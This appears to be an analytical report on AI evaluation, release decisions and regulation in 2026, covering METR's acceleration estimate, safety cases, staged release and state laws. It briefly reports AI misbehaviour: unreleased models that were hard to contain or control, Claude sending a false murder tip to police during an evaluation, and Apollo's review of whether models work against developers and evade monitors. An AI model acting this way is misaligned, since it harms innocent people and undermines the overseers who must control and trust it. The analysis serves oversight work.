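On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study of this kind so far. METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The answer affects every other safety test, because testers have less time to examine each model if the next one arrives sooner.

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised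 if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Messier work may have sped up less.

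METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, which is much better than silent removal. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have read it differently, so anyone who accepts the estimate is partly trusting METR's judgement. A second team with the same access could test that judgement without any further publication.

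METR also compared its findings with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, and it thought the public report understated the acceleration.

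*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public report with a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the public report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

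Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### From a result to a decision

A threshold alone may not decide a release when the estimate is close to the limit. Suppose the hospital will accept a model that misses no more than 5% of collapsed lungs, and the model misses 12 out of 300. The observed miss rate of 4% is within the limit, but its 95% upper bound is about 6.4%. For the upper bound to stay within 5%, the model could miss at most eight. Before the test, the committee should write down which of the two figures must meet the limit and what happens if the model fails. If it chooses after seeing the result, it can justify whatever it already wanted to do.

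One number can't cover everything that might go wrong. Nuclear power and some other dangerous industries therefore use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. The hospital's main claim might be that using the model won't delay the diagnosis of more collapsed lungs than the present queue does. That would rest on smaller claims:

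- The model misses fewer than 5% of cases on each machine and in each age group.
- Radiologists still catch most of the cases it misses.
- The software attaches the right X-ray to the right note.
- Staff will notice within a month if any of this changes.

Writing the argument out shows which claims have little evidence. A hospital might have an excellent study for the first claim and no evidence for the second.

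Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts would mean little if monitors couldn't detect that reasoning. A developer has an interest in overlooking weak points like this, so somebody else should look for flaws in the argument.

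Even if the case for release is good enough, the release can proceed in stages, each with a written condition for moving on and another for going back. Suppose a fault that no test revealed harms one patient in 1,000. In a first stage of 2,000 patients, it would harm about two people before anyone understood the problem, while in a full release to 200,000 it could harm 200. For the first stage to prevent that larger harm, monitoring has to be good enough to detect those two cases.

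Withdrawing a model also needs planning. The hospital should decide who may switch the model off in the middle of the night and how radiologists will then order the queue. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on the company's own computers, but a developer that lets people download a model can't recall the copies.

### The decisions of November 2026

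On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

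These steps show that a leading company can hold back a product. They may also cost less than executives fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

They are less convincing as an example of results deciding a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as willing to extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can't check a company's satisfaction the way they could check a miss rate.

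The training delay may also achieve little. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race in which US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. In the same model, the 14-day wait, if the company kept to it, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

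They also doubt that safety arguments are the right basis for pacing AI development at present, and prefer a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power, whereas experts will disagree about whether a safety argument is sound. But a cap doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release, so it can't replace testing.

Some employees have stronger doubts than their companies' announcements suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training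 to stop. There is also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

The report's sources are unnamed, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common these views are. But the people who know the tests best provide valuable evidence, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic update.

OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. Claude sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during an internal evaluation, which supports Anthropic's point about internal use. If internal use can cause harm, testing a model only just before public release is too late to prevent it. Amodei therefore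 proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.

### What the law requires

A law can require a company to test its models, publish information about them, or both. A company that has to publish its results but can choose its tests might report only the easy ones. If the law requires testing but not publication, buyers may have no way to check even excellent work.

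| Law | Testing | Publishing and reporting | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness | State accuracy in the instructions for use | August 2026 or 2027 as passed; the European Commission later proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Since August 2025 |
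| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer's own safety framework | Publish the framework; report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Left to the developer's own safety framework | Publish the framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Similar to California and New York | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

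The EU's high-risk rules come closest to what the hospital needs, because they cover how a system performs in its intended use. As passed in 2024, the Act would apply them from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, a hospital that buys an X-ray model in December 2026 can't yet rely on these rules, though separate laws on medical devices do apply. The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models are already in force, and the Commission can fine their developers from August 2026.

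The three state laws apply to developers of the largest models and mainly address catastrophic risk. None would require anyone to check whether GPT-6 Astra reads X-rays accurately. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes a promise to run a certain test binding but also gives developers some reason to promise less. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

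International commitments are weaker. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which six countries and ten companies signed, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. In the earlier White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

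Amodei wants US federal law to go much further by having government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects the government's judgements to be disputed, given the state of the science. That seems right, and it is a reason to require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

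### Objections to mandatory testing

Compulsory tests can favour large firms because much of the cost is fixed. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. New York's revenue threshold spares small companies this burden, but it also exempts a small vendor of an X-ray model, which could harm patients more directly than most chatbots do. Rules based on how a model is used, such as the EU's high-risk rules, cover such vendors but impose the fixed cost on small companies again. Governments could lower that cost by paying for shared test sets.

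Testing also delays good systems, and patients can die while they wait. Suppose a good X-ray model would prevent one death a month across the hospitals that want it, a bad one would cause three, and each version stays in use for 24 months. If 80% of new models are good, releasing them all untested prevents 24 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), or about five deaths per model on average. A six-month test that stops every bad model leaves 18 months of use and prevents 18 × 0.8, or about 14. But if 95% of new models are good, releasing them untested prevents about 19 deaths and testing first prevents about 17. Testing is therefore worth the delay only if bad models are common enough or harmful enough, and regulators often won't know how common they are until somebody has tested many models. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a bad model in use, so it overstates the benefit of testing if monitoring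 works well.

The most serious objection is that a weak test can do more harm than no test, because people relax once a system has passed. The US regulator left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An official pass for an AI model could similarly give hospitals a reason to skip their own tests. Stating on the certificate exactly which version and use the testers examined would reduce this danger, as would keeping the developer liable for harm after a pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei supports keeping developers liable.

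Aviation is a useful model in some respects, since investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can ground a whole fleet. But nobody can calculate a neural network's errors the way engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear.

Medicines are a closer comparison for the X-ray model. Regulators approve a drug for a stated use after trials in patients, then keep collecting reports of harm because even a trial of several thousand people can miss a rare side effect. This supports using limited release to gather evidence that no earlier test can supply. The comparison fails in other ways, because a drug stays the same after approval, while a vendor may update a model every month. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, unlike GPT-6 Astra, and it can't recognise that it is in a trial, as a model might.

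Limited release works best when harm is gradual and reversible, as it mostly is when a model misorders X-rays for a radiologist who still reads every one. It is a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because one user in the first small group could do irreversible damage. For that kind of risk, the evidence has to come before anyone outside the company can use the model.
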